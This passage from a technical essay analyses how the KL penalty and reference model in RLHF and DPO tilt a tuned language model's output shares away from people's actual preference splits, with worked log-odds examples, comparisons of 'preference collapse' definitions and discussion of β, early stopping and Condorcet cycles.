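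The bottom right corner shows the correct 70% only by coincidence. The reference model leans towards the minority's response exactly as strongly as the population leans the other way, and halving β doubles the weight on the population's log-odds, which is just enough to cancel that lean and leave 70%. The same β gives 84% and 96% with the other two reference models. With a reference share of 80%, no value of β gives 70%, because the tuned share is always above 80%. In practice, the population share and reference share vary between pairs of responses, so a single β can't correct them all.

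The tilt has no β in it, so weakening the penalty does not reduce it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts, which helps to explain why. The negative of the divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average of ln π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Entropy, −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), is highest when all responses are equally likely. Subtracting the penalty is therefore equivalent to adding two bonuses, both with weight β. One is for spreading probability across responses, and the other is for producing responses that have high probability under the reference model.

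With an 80/20 reference model and β at 1, the second bonus gives coffee an extra lead of ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.39, on top of its reward. Halving β halves this extra lead, but it also halves the bonus for spread, so the policy responds twice as strongly to any lead. These changes cancel, so the reference model still adds 1.39 to the log-odds. A smaller β does make the reward count for more, which sharpens the population's preference.

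The reference model's bias also limits how much variety the penalty can protect. Rafailov and colleagues make the usual claim that the penalty maintains diversity and keeps the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer. With an even-handed reference model and β at 1, it does keep a 70/30 split where pure maximisation would give 100/0, but a one-sided reference model has little variety to preserve. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the tuned policy does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few responses. But any positive probability satisfies this result, including the 1.5% left for the response that 60% of people preferred.

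### Equal rewards leave the reference model's ratio intact

If people have no overall preference between two responses, the two responses have equal rewards and L(p*) is zero. Dividing zero by β still gives zero, so the rule reduces to L(tuned share) = L(p_ref). The tuned policy therefore keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses at every value of β.

Two responses with equal rewards keep the reference model's ratio even when other responses have different rewards. For example, suppose a reference model suggests coffee 60% of the time, tea 20% and water 20%. People like coffee and tea equally, so both have a reward of 0, and water has a reward of −1. When β is 1, the tuned policy suggests coffee 69% of the time, tea 23% and water 8%. When β is 0.1, water almost disappears and the split is 75% coffee and 25% tea. Training moves probability away from water, but coffee remains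 three times as likely as tea, even though people like the two equally.

The reference model's bias also survives when the reward comes from checking answers. Suppose that, in Slocum and colleagues' geometry problems, classical constructions and coordinates both reach the right answer and earn the same reward. If the reference model uses constructions 95% of the time and coordinates 5%, the tuned policy keeps that 19-to-1 ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists equal checkable rewards among the common settings in which the distribution the objective targets tends to put most of its probability on a narrow set of answers.

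The reference model matters most when two responses have equal rewards. If training only maximises reward, any mixture of two equally good responses is optimal. With even a tiny KL penalty, the only optimal mixture is the one that keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this ratio, because they only confirm that people are indifferent between the two responses.

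### Why direct preference optimisation has the same effect

Because DPO skips the separate reward model, it might appear to avoid the problem. But Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the tuned policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π_tuned(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Any policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of how much more likely it makes a response than the reference model does. The ln Z term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses compete. Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula and train the policy with the same loss that standard RLHF uses for its reward model:

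−ln σ(β · ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β · ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

Here y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model's probabilities in the loss.

With enough comparisons, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two implicit rewards equals the population's log-odds. For two responses, that means

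β · (L(policy's share) − L(p_ref)) = L(p*)

This is the log-odds rule with its terms rearranged. With β at 1, if 70% of people prefer coffee and the reference model suggests it 80% of the time, DPO's best policy, like RLHF's, suggests it 90% of the time.

The training process shows how the double counting happens. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero regardless of how likely the response is. Each comparison then pushes the winning response's probability up and the losing one's down. The push is proportional to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the losing response would win. At the start, this probability is one-half for every comparison.

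Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, 70% of the population prefers coffee, and β is 1. Out of 100 comparisons, 70 push the policy towards coffee and 30 push it towards tea. At first every push is equally strong, so the policy moves away from the correct split it started with. The pushes balance only when each comparison won by coffee has a weight of 0.3 and each one won by tea has a weight of 0.7, since 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 are both 21. At that point, coffee's implicit reward is 0.85 higher than tea's, and the policy suggests coffee 84.5% of the time.

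Rafailov and colleagues were not trying to make a model's answers match the share of people who hold each view. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues also exempt such questions from matching, so the disagreement concerns matters of taste, where DPO's target contains the same bias from the reference model as standard RLHF's.

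The equivalence requires that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, β is positive, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum. The comparisons must also show how the population's preferences are split. If a pair has only one label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the winner's implicit reward grows, so a network that fitted every pair separately would drive the losing response's probability towards zero. In practice, this effect is limited because a network shares its weights across prompts and training stops after a limited number of steps. DPO can therefore overshoot or fall short of its theoretical optimum.

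More data would reduce errors of that kind by giving a better estimate of the population's split. It would not remove the tilt, because the policy that DPO approaches as its estimates improve is itself tilted. Skobelev and colleagues also distinguish errors that come from having too little preference data from distortions in the optimum of preference training, which they treat as persisting however much data there is.

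## When a preference is disregarded

If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea and the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, a model tuned with β at 1 suggests tea about 10% of the time. That is a third as often as a policy that matched people's preferences would, but under preference collapse the model would practically never suggest tea.

### An exact zero and a working threshold

Xiao and colleagues describe preference collapse as an imbalance in which the tuned policy's probabilities for two responses approach 0% and 100%. They derive it from the rule that the tuned policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that the rewards imply. If the reference model never gives a response, the product is zero, so the tuned policy never gives it either, however many people prefer it. The tuned policy also always gives a response that the reference model always gives.

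Strictly, this covers only reference shares of exactly 0% and 100%, and a language model never has those. Its final layer computes probabilities with an exponential function, so every token, and therefore every string of tokens, keeps a probability above zero. The tuned policy then gives every response a positive probability too. (Many developers sample only from the likeliest tokens, which can turn a tiny probability into an exact zero, but that happens after training and doesn't depend on the KL penalty.)

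Collapse must therefore be defined as either a limit, which the tuned share approaches as the reference share approaches 0% or 100%, or a threshold. Xiao and colleagues switch between the two definitions. They treat a reference model that splits 99 to 1 as completely one-sided, and in an appendix they count a tuned share above 99% as collapse. A similar, workable definition is that a preference has collapsed when a response that a sizeable share of people prefer gets less than 1% of the combined probability of the two responses being compared. The 1% is a convention, but the definition needs the "sizeable share" condition because a response that one person in 200 prefers should be rare under a matching policy too.

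An idea similar to putting a floor under small probabilities looked unpromising in robot control. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a KL penalty towards a reference policy that imitated an expert. The penalty for departing from the reference policy's preferred movement grows without limit as that policy becomes more certain. The learned reference policies were most certain in situations that the expert had never demonstrated, where their predictions were poor. Rudner and colleagues argue that a floor on the reference policy's uncertainty would keep the penalty finite, but that the penalty would still pull the robot towards those poor predictions. The parallel is loose, since their problem was slow and unstable learning rather than a divided public, but it illustrates how little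 protection comes from only ruling out an infinite penalty.

### Competing uses of the term

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) use "preference collapse" differently in their survey of preference learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They state as a theorem, which they credit to Xiao and colleagues, that maximising expected reward without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues do prove this, but they call it "modal collapse" and use it to argue that training needs some regulariser. The "preference collapse" in their title happens with the KL penalty in place.

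The two meanings suggest opposite remedies. Someone who learned the term from Raheja and Pochhi would expect a KL penalty to prevent the problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, based on its proof that no response's probability reaches zero. Each claim is correct about a different limit of the log-odds rule.

| What changes | Limit of the tuned share | Whose preference disappears |
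|---|---|---|
| β falls towards 0 | 100% for the response most people prefer | The minority's |
| The reference share of a response falls towards 0% | 0% for that response | That of its supporters, even if they are the majority |
| β grows without limit | The reference share | That of anyone the reference model already disregarded |

Raheja and Pochhi describe what happens when β reaches zero. Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with a reference share near 0% or 100%. The guarantee in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies to every case short of these limits, but it rules out only an exact zero. The researchers who proved it also added a separate entropy bonus in training, and accuracy on a maths test fell from 85.2% to 80.9% when they removed it. That test measured how well their system caught errors, so it isn't evidence about variety, but they evidently didn't find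 the KL penalty sufficient for everything they wanted.

The limits can also have opposite effects. A small enough reference share makes a response disappear at any fixed β, but a small enough β makes it dominate at any fixed reference share. For example, if 70% of people prefer a response that the reference model gives one time in a million, it becomes as likely as its rival when β is about 0.06.

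Mode collapse is a related but separate problem. It usually means that a model produces a narrow range of outputs, regardless of what people prefer. If 99.5% of people want the same answer, a model that nearly always gives it has little variety but disregards no sizeable group. Conversely, a model can phrase a recommendation for coffee in many ways but disregard people who prefer tea by never mentioning it.

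Raheja and Pochhi are inconsistent about the cause of mode collapse. In their introduction they attribute it to overly strong KL penalties, but in their list of failure modes they attribute it to weak regularisation and recommend a stronger penalty. Both can happen, because a weak penalty lets the policy concentrate on the highest-reward responses, while a strong one preserves any narrowness already in the reference model. A developer needs to know which is happening before changing β.

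Reward collapse has a similar name to preference collapse, but it is a fault in the reward model. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, found that late in training, reward models trained on rankings produce the same distribution of rewards for very different prompts. A request for a short story about your best friend should produce a continuous range of rewards, while a question about the capital of New Zealand should produce only high or low ones, but the two distributions looked identical. The researchers attribute this mainly to a training objective that takes too little account of the prompt.

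Weijie Su co-wrote both papers, and Xiao and colleagues cite reward collapse as a reason not to train a reward model for too long. But a perfect reward model is by definition free of reward collapse, so reward collapse doesn't explain preference collapse in the case that matters most to their argument. The two problems could still compound each other, because if reward collapse exaggerates the differences between stories, tuning sharpens people's preferences on those prompts just as a smaller β would.

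### How one-sided the reference model must be

The log-odds of 99% are 4.60. A response therefore falls below 1% when the log-odds against it from the reference model and from the population, the latter divided by β, add up to more than that:

L(rival's reference share) + L(rival's population share)/β > 4.60

Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea. The population's log-odds against tea are 0.41, and the preference for tea collapses when the total log-odds against it exceed about 4.6. With β at 1, the reference model has to contribute the other 4.19, which means suggesting coffee more than 98.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the population's log-odds are multiplied by ten, to 4.05. The reference model then has to add only 0.54, which means suggesting coffee 63% of the time.

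The next table gives the same threshold for other populations. If the rival response's reference share is above the value listed, the response in question falls below 1%.

| People who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.7% | 94.8% | 2% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 63% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 60% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

When β is 1, collapse requires a very one-sided reference model, and the population's preference makes little difference. A reference model that leans 80/20 or even 95/5 distorts the result but doesn't make a 30% preference vanish. When β is 0.1, a response that 30% of people prefer disappears unless the reference model gives it at least 98% of the probability. The majority's response is safer than at β = 1, since the reference model would have to favour the other response by more than 5,000 to 1 to eliminate it.

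Xiao and colleagues give one such case. They note that with β at 0.1 and a perfect reward model, a population share above 70% leads to a tuned share above 99%, which they also call a preference collapse. Their 70% threshold is conservative. With an unbiased reference model, a population share above 61% is enough to push the tuned share above 99%, and a population share of 70% leads to a tuned share of 99.98%.

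The sharpening in this example comes entirely from a small β, not from any bias in the reference model. So Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for effects with two different causes, and Raheja and Pochhi use it for the extreme case of one of them.

These values of β assume that rewards are on the log-odds scale, where a gap of 0.85 means a 70/30 split. Doubling both the rewards and β changes nothing, so we can't tell from a β of 0.1 in training code how strongly the training sharpens preferences unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

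### Why adjusting β is not a general cure

A single β can't correct every pair of responses, but it can sometimes correct one. Setting the tuned log-odds equal to the population's and solving gives

1/β = 1 − L(p_ref)/L(p*)

Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee and the reference model suggests it only 20% of the time. The ratio of the reference model's log-odds to people's is −1.39/0.85, or −1.64. Subtracting this from 1 gives 1/β = 2.64, so β is about 0.38. At a reference share of 80%, where no β works, as shown earlier, the same calculation gives 1/β = −0.64. A suitable β exists only when the reference model favours the popular response less strongly than people do. If it favours that response exactly as strongly, 1/β is zero, so the match is preserved only by an infinitely strong penalty, which is equivalent to not training the model.

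Matching every pair with the same β requires

ln π_ref(y) = (1 − 1/β) · r(y) + a constant

for every response y. With β at 1, the right-hand side is just a constant, so the reference model must make all responses equally likely. With β below 1, the multiplier on the reward is negative, and the reference model must favour responses in the opposite order to people. With β above 1, it must have the same preferences as people, but in a weaker form. At β = 2, for instance, it would have to split 60/40 where people split 70/30.

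No ordinary training process would produce any of these relationships exactly. On the three-drink menu, the rewards are 0.85 for coffee, 0 for tea and −1 for water, and the reference model suggests them 45%, 35% and 20% of the time. This case is favourable because the reference model ranks the drinks in the same order as people, only less strongly. Even so, each pair needs a different β to match people's preferences: 1.42 for coffee and tea, 1.78 for coffee and water, and 2.27 for tea and water.

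Tuning β can't reliably prevent preference collapse, even if we don't require the model to match preferences exactly. In one example, 90% of people prefer one of two responses to a prompt, and the reference model also gives that response 90% of the time. The less popular response stays above 1% only if β is greater than 0.92. On a second prompt, 70% of people prefer a response that the reference model gives just 0.1% of the time, and this response climbs above 1% only if β is less than 0.37. No single β keeps both of these responses above 1%, and values between 0.37 and 0.92 leave both below it.

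β does have a legitimate use in correcting the scale of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues point out that maximising reward minus β times the divergence is equivalent to dividing every reward by β and leaving the divergence unweighted. If a reward model has overfitted and doubles every gap, a β of 2 restores the correct sizes. On this basis, they treat β as a setting that calibrates an imperfect reward model and suggest that its effect on the bias is then relatively minor.

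That defence works only if the reward model exaggerates or understates all gaps by the same factor, and it leaves the reference model's tilt untouched. It also doesn't fit very well with the values they tested (0.1, 0.5 and 1). Dividing by a number below 1 enlarges the rewards, which would help if the reward model understated people's preferences, but the overfitting they describe normally makes a reward model exaggerate those preferences.

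### Why reference shares are so often extreme

When β is 1, a preference is disregarded only if the reference model favours one response by about 99 to 1. According to Xiao and colleagues, this is the usual situation. For each prompt in the HH-RLHF dialogue data, they generated two random responses and calculated the reference model's share for one of them, using both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Histograms of the shares cluster near 0% and 100% for both models, while the reward model's shares for the same pairs are spread much more evenly over the whole range. Xiao and colleagues conclude that preference collapse occurs in practice.

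They say they don't know the exact cause, but suggest that differences in length could explain it. Each additional token makes a response less probable, and the tokens' log-probabilities add up. If a typical token has a probability of about 37%, whose natural logarithm is about −1, each token lowers the response's log-probability by one nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A 50-token response then has a log-probability of −50 and a 100-token response has one of −100, so the reference model's log-odds in favour of the shorter response are 50.

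People's preferences have little effect compared with this. If 70% of them prefer the longer response, its reward is 0.85 higher, and with β at 1 the log-odds against it fall from 50 to 49.15. The two responses would be equally likely only if the reward gap were 50. Even with β at 0.1, the gap would have to be 5, which means that more than 99% of people would have to prefer the longer response.

One nat per token is realistic. Xiao and colleagues report entropies of 0.92 to 1.05 for Llama-2-7B after tuning with the KL penalty, and 1.79 to 1.85 for OPT-1.3B. Their formula defines entropy for a whole response, but the responses averaged around 110 tokens and had perplexities between about 5 and 7, so entropies this low make sense only as averages per token.

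Two responses of the same length can also have extreme shares, because some responses contain more unusual words than others and these differences add up. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and each token's negative log-probability under the reference model varies independently with a mean and standard deviation of one nat. The total for each response then has a standard deviation of 10 nats, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 14. The reference share is below 1% or above 99% when this difference exceeds 4.60 nats in either direction, which would happen for about three-quarters of pairs if the differences are normally distributed.

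This makes the histograms easy to believe, but they show only the reference model and the reward model, not the tuned policy. If training gets near the optimum, the odds rule implies that the tuned policy is just as extreme. This is plausible even if training doesn't get that far, because the tuned models stayed close to the reference model, with a reported divergence of at most 0.05, probably also per token. The claim that tuning leaves extreme ratios in place is therefore very likely true as a statement about pairs of strings.

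### Strings and opinions

One string can be billions of times more probable than another without any opinion being at risk of being disregarded. Suppose a writer likes coffee and tea equally and composes a new paragraph each time someone asks for a suggestion. Any particular paragraph would have a minute probability, and one half as long would be vastly more probable. Histograms comparing pairs of this writer's paragraphs would also pile up at 0% and 100%.

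Suppose the reference model recommends coffee half the time, always in 50 tokens, and tea half the time, always in 100 tokens. At one nat per token, it has about e^50 typical ways of recommending coffee and e^100 of recommending tea. Each coffee answer is about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as each tea answer, but there are more tea answers by the same factor, so the totals are equal. Comparing individual answers would therefore suggest total collapse onto coffee, even though the model recommends both drinks equally often.

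To find out what tuning does to an opinion, we have to add up the tuned probabilities of all the strings that express it:

π_tuned(A) / π_tuned(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · (mean of e^(r/β) for A) / (mean of e^(r/β) for B)

Here A and B are opinions, π(A) is the total probability of all the responses that express A, and each mean is over the reference model's responses that express that opinion. If every way of expressing an opinion has the same reward, this is the odds rule with the reference model's probability of the *opinion* in place of its probability of a string. In the example, if every coffee answer has a reward 0.85 higher than every tea answer, tuning with β at 1 produces coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. This is the split people want, even though the policy fails to match their preferences on every pair of strings that mixes the two drinks.

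A policy that matched every such pair would be much worse, because the problem of counting phrasings is large enough here to cause a collapse of its own. Each tea answer would have three-sevenths of the probability of each coffee answer, as the votes require. But there are e^50 times as many tea answers, so the model would almost never suggest coffee, which 70% of people prefer.

The histograms therefore don't show whether any opinion disappeared. The two responses to a prompt may express the same view at different lengths, opposite views, or no view at all, and many of the prompts in HH-RLHF are ordinary requests for help. Two random samples also can't show how often the model takes each side.

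Moderate ratios between strings wouldn't guarantee that opinions are preserved, because answers expressing the same opinion may have different rewards. Suppose the reference model recommends coffee and tea equally often, in answers of the same length and probability. All the answers have a reward of 0, except for one coffee answer in a hundred, which has charming wording and a reward of 1. If labellers compared random coffee answers with random tea answers, they would prefer the coffee answer 50.2% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned policy recommends coffee 50.4% of the time, close to the labellers' preference. With β at 0.1, the charming answers become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, and tea falls to less than 0.5%. Tea nearly disappears because no tea answer is worded as charmingly, even though labellers would prefer tea in almost half of comparisons and the reference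 model recommended both drinks equally often.

The string-level evidence is most relevant when each opinion is expressed by one short string, such as a word, a yes or no, or a letter in a multiple-choice question. The reference model's share for the string is then its share for the opinion, and the thresholds above apply directly. Length hardly matters here, so the explanation Xiao and colleagues suggest for their histograms wouldn't account for extreme shares. Any one-sidedness would have to come from what the reference model learned about the opinions themselves.

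For longer answers, the direct test is to sample many responses to the same prompt, sort them by the opinion they express, and compare the proportions, both before and after tuning, with people's own preferences. This doesn't take very many samples. A view with a 1% share will be missing from 300 independent answers only about 5% of the time, so a view that never appears in such a sample has very probably fallen below the threshold. Sorting the answers is harder, because someone has to decide which differences in wording amount to differences in opinion.

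## Why a perfect reward model does not remove the bias

Xiao and colleagues claim that even with a perfect reward model, a tuned model would still misrepresent what people like. They accept that flaws in the reward model can also cause this, because developers may collect too few comparisons, hire unrepresentative labellers or overfit the network, and they discuss those problems separately.

### The argument step by step

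The claim follows from five premises:

1. The reward model is exact, so the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the population share.
2. The policy can represent any distribution over responses.
3. Training finds the policy that maximises the objective.
4. β is 1, and the reference model does not give all responses the same probability.
5. The policy ought to match people's preferences.

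If the network can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, the tuned policy's log-odds for a pair of responses equal the reference model's log-odds, L(p_ref), plus the reward gap. With an exact reward model, that gap is the population's log-odds, L(p*). Since the reference model isn't uniform, L(p_ref) is nonzero for at least one pair, and the tuned policy's split for that pair differs from the population's. This is a bias if the policy ought to match people's preferences.

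The argument assumes a flawless reward model, network and optimiser. No real training run satisfies the assumptions about the network and the training, but they favour RLHF, and the policy still doesn't match the population's split. The limits of real networks are therefore an objection only if they happen to push the policy towards that split.

Xiao and colleagues state flatly that standard RLHF does not produce the matching policy. This is slightly too strong, since they note an exception (β = 1 with a uniform reference model), and a particular β can also happen to cancel a particular reference model's bias. It is safer to say that, apart from the exception they note, no combination of β and reference model gives the matching policy for *every* set of preferences people might have.

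Better data doesn't remove the bias, because it only makes the reward model more accurate. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, the reference model suggests it 80% of the time, and β is 1. An estimate of the population share from 100 comparisons will typically fall between 65% and 75%, which leads the tuned model to suggest coffee between 88% and 92% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, that range typically narrows to between 90.1% and 90.5%. As the number of comparisons grows, the tuned model's share approaches 90.3% instead of 70%.

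### What "perfect" could mean

The argument is about a reward model that reproduces population shares exactly, which Xiao and colleagues call an oracle. "Perfect reward model" could reasonably mean two other things, and the reference model's influence has different consequences for each.

A reward could measure how much good a response does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notion, distinguishing the true reward from the learned one and treating the average true reward as the quantity that training should raise. In the earlier example, one person prefers coffee by 5 and the other prefers tea by 10. Their votes are split evenly, but the average reward favours tea by 2.5, so the policy that does the most good always suggests tea. If the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time, the tuned policy with β at 1 suggests tea only 11% of the time.

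The reference model does harm here too, but the developer can fix this by lowering β towards zero. If a reward measures welfare correctly for every possible response, it has no errors for the policy to exploit, so there is little reason to keep the penalty. Lowering β doesn't work for a reward model that reproduces population shares, because without the penalty the policy would give the majority's response every time.

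A reward could also be perfect in the sense that it never marks a wrong answer as right or a right one as wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The odds rule then applies to correctness:

L(tuned share of correct answers) = L(reference share of correct answers) + 1/β

To get 90% correct answers, a developer needs a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer does too, but the correct answers keep the same proportions as in the reference model. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, which become 20%, 44% and 36% in the limit.

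In mathematics, it is usually harmless for the reference model to determine the proportions of accepted answers, because nobody is entitled to different proportions. It would matter a great deal for opinions, because a verifier that accepted every reasonable opinion would leave the balance between them entirely to the reference model.

### Accuracy and compensation

Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to a constant, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, and multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different tuned policies. A test of how often a reward model ranks the preferred response higher gives the same score even if the model doubles every gap between rewards, so a model with a perfect score may be far from perfect in the sense the argument requires.

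Neither shifting nor rescaling the rewards removes the reference model's tilt. Cancelling the tilt requires a different adjustment for each response. To find it, we look for an altered reward r′ that makes the tuned policy equal the matching policy:

π_ref(y) · e^(r′(y)/β) = e^r(y) · a constant

Taking logarithms and dropping the constant gives

r′(y) = β · r(y) − β · ln π_ref(y)

The first term undoes the sharpening or flattening that β causes. The second is a bonus for responses that the reference model rarely gives. With an 80/20 reference model and β = 1, the two terms together give the 7-to-12 odds worked out earlier, so coffee's reward is 0.54 below tea's.

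Reward-model training discourages a reward gap that compensates for the reference model's bias. If 70% of labellers choose coffee, the average loss is 0.84 for the compensating gap, compared with 0.61 for the accurate one. A reward model would learn to compensate only if labellers favoured responses *because* the reference model seldom writes them. Labellers don't see the reference model's probabilities, and if they prefer typical text, they tend to favour responses it writes often.

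Compensation also has a cost. If we put r′ into the objective, the reference model drops out completely:

E[β · r(y) − β · ln π_ref(y)] − β · E[ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)] = β · (E[r(y)] − E[ln π(y)])

The remaining objective is β times the sum of the reward and the policy's entropy, with no term to keep the policy close to readable text. If β is 1, a gibberish string with probability e^−100 under the reference model would receive a bonus of 100.

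### The reference model as a prior

Two years before Xiao and colleagues criticised the formula for the tuned policy, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted it as a Bayesian update in which the reference model's influence is intentional. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility and multiplies it by how well the possibility fits the evidence. In their interpretation, π_ref is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and the tuned policy is the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian updates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty makes the update small.

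Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were truly the best, we would not want a model to give only that response. They attribute this collapse to pure reward maximisation and say that the KL penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. Xiao and colleagues agree about maximisation but disagree that the original model's distribution of responses is the right one to preserve.

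The Bayesian defence works well when the reward concerns one aspect of a response and the reference model is a good guide to the rest. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The sensible target is the original model with responses that contain swearing removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The reference model is also a good guide to grammar and coherence, because pre-training teaches a language model much more about them than labellers' comparisons teach a reward model.

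This defence is weaker for opinions, because multiplying odds is correct only if the evidence adds new information. Suppose clues in a conversation are four times as likely to come from a coffee drinker as from a tea drinker, and 70% of people prefer coffee. The product of the odds is 28 to 3, so there is about a 90% chance that this user prefers coffee. But a perfect reward model receives the same conversation and would already have taken the clues into account. If the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time partly because coffee is popular in its training text, multiplying the odds also counts that popularity twice.

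An ordinary prior fades as data accumulates. Suppose someone initially believes that 80% of people prefer coffee, as firmly as if they had asked ten people. If they then see 700 out of 1,000 people choose coffee, their estimate becomes 70.1%. In RLHF, the reference model's odds of 4 to 1 remain a factor in the trained model's odds however many comparisons the developer collects. The reward encodes how the population splits, but not how much evidence supports that split.

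The defence of KL regularisation is weakest when the reward model is perfect. Relying partly on the reference model is a reasonable safeguard when the reward model is poor, but that reliance should shrink as the reward model improves, and nothing in the objective makes it shrink. Korbak and colleagues concede that their framework offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that labellers disagree enough to make a single "ground truth" problematic.

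Their framework doesn't require the reference model as the prior. They separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it, and they mention that the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution is to exponentiate and normalise it. Doing only that gives the matching policy. In Bayesian terms, Xiao and colleagues are therefore asking for a flat prior. A flat prior over token strings favours gibberish, so a better one would favour fluent text and be neutral between opinions. A reference model favours fluent text, but it also favours some opinions over others.

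### Stopping before the optimum

Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to do this, and that it can reduce the bias somewhat but not eliminate it, because the optimum itself is biased. For some pairs of responses, stopping early does not even reduce the bias.

Training starts at the reference model's split between the responses and moves toward the tuned policy's split. Suppose the first response's share moves steadily from one to the other, 70% of people prefer that response, and β is 1.

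| Reference share | Share at the optimum | When the policy is closest to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | At the optimum |
| 50% | 70% | At the optimum |
| 60% | 78% | Partway through training |
| 80% | 90% | Before training starts |

Early stopping matches people's preferences only in the third row, where the reference model leans the same way as people but less strongly. In the first two rows it makes the result worse, and in the last it limits the damage that training causes. A smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference model, so the model's preference passes through 70% on more pairs during training. But it does so at different times for different pairs, and the developer has to stop training on all of them at once.

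Stopping early may also keep the policy close to the reference model, much as a penalty does. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, training with an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as training without one and stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. A developer who removes the penalty and stops early could therefore keep much of the reference model's influence.

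The formula for the tuned policy describes only where training ends, so it doesn't help to choose a stopping point. Korbak and colleagues mention that average reward in RLHF has been observed to grow roughly with the square root of the divergence, and say that their Bayesian account does not yet explain this.

### Networks that cannot represent the target

Dymetman shows that when a network can't represent the tuned policy exactly, it can produce a much narrower version of it, rather than the blurred one we might expect.

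Dymetman's toy model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. A verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens are the same. Dymetman restricts the policy so that the third token can depend only on the second, which leaves the policy no direct way to make the third token match the first.

With β at 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. When the reference model is restricted to valid sequences, the six that mix tokens together have about 49% of the probability.

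The objective explains this behaviour. With β at 0.1, one more percentage point of valid output offsets 0.1 nats of extra divergence, so the policy can score higher by giving up variety to avoid errors. A limited network can avoid errors most easily by repeating a few safe outputs. Dymetman found other settings of the same network that came much closer to the reference model's distribution over valid sequences, so the network's limits alone didn't force this result. Even when he removed those limits so that the network could represent the target, training collapsed at small values of β.

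Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. His task also has right and wrong answers, whereas Xiao and colleagues study tastes, and the pressure is ten times weaker at a β of 1 than at 0.1. Something similar could still plausibly happen with opinions. If a network writes good arguments more reliably for one side than for the other, a small β would favour the side it writes well. The limits of real networks are therefore no reason to expect less bias than the formula predicts.

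### Populations that fit no reward model

A perfect reward model may not exist. Suppose three people rank three drinks as follows:

- coffee, tea, water
- tea, water, coffee
- water, coffee, tea

Among three people, two prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to water, and two prefer water to coffee. A reward model would have to score coffee above tea, tea above water and water above coffee, which is impossible. Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

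*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a population's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that if three or more labellers each rank all the responses with some randomness, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Language models can give an enormous number of responses, so cycles are almost certain under these assumptions. But a cycle may consist of slightly different wordings of the same answer, so the theorem doesn't show that cycles between *opinions* are common.

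Reproducing the exact shares is harder still. Suppose 70% of people rank the drinks coffee, tea, water and the other 30% rank them in the reverse order. Every pair then splits 70/30, with no cycle. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model needs a reward gap of 0.85 to produce a 70/30 split. But if coffee's reward is 0.85 above tea's and tea's is 0.85 above water's, the model predicts that 84.5% of people prefer coffee to water. Even the best compromise is wrong about all three pairs, predicting 64% for coffee over tea and for tea over water, and 76% for coffee over water.

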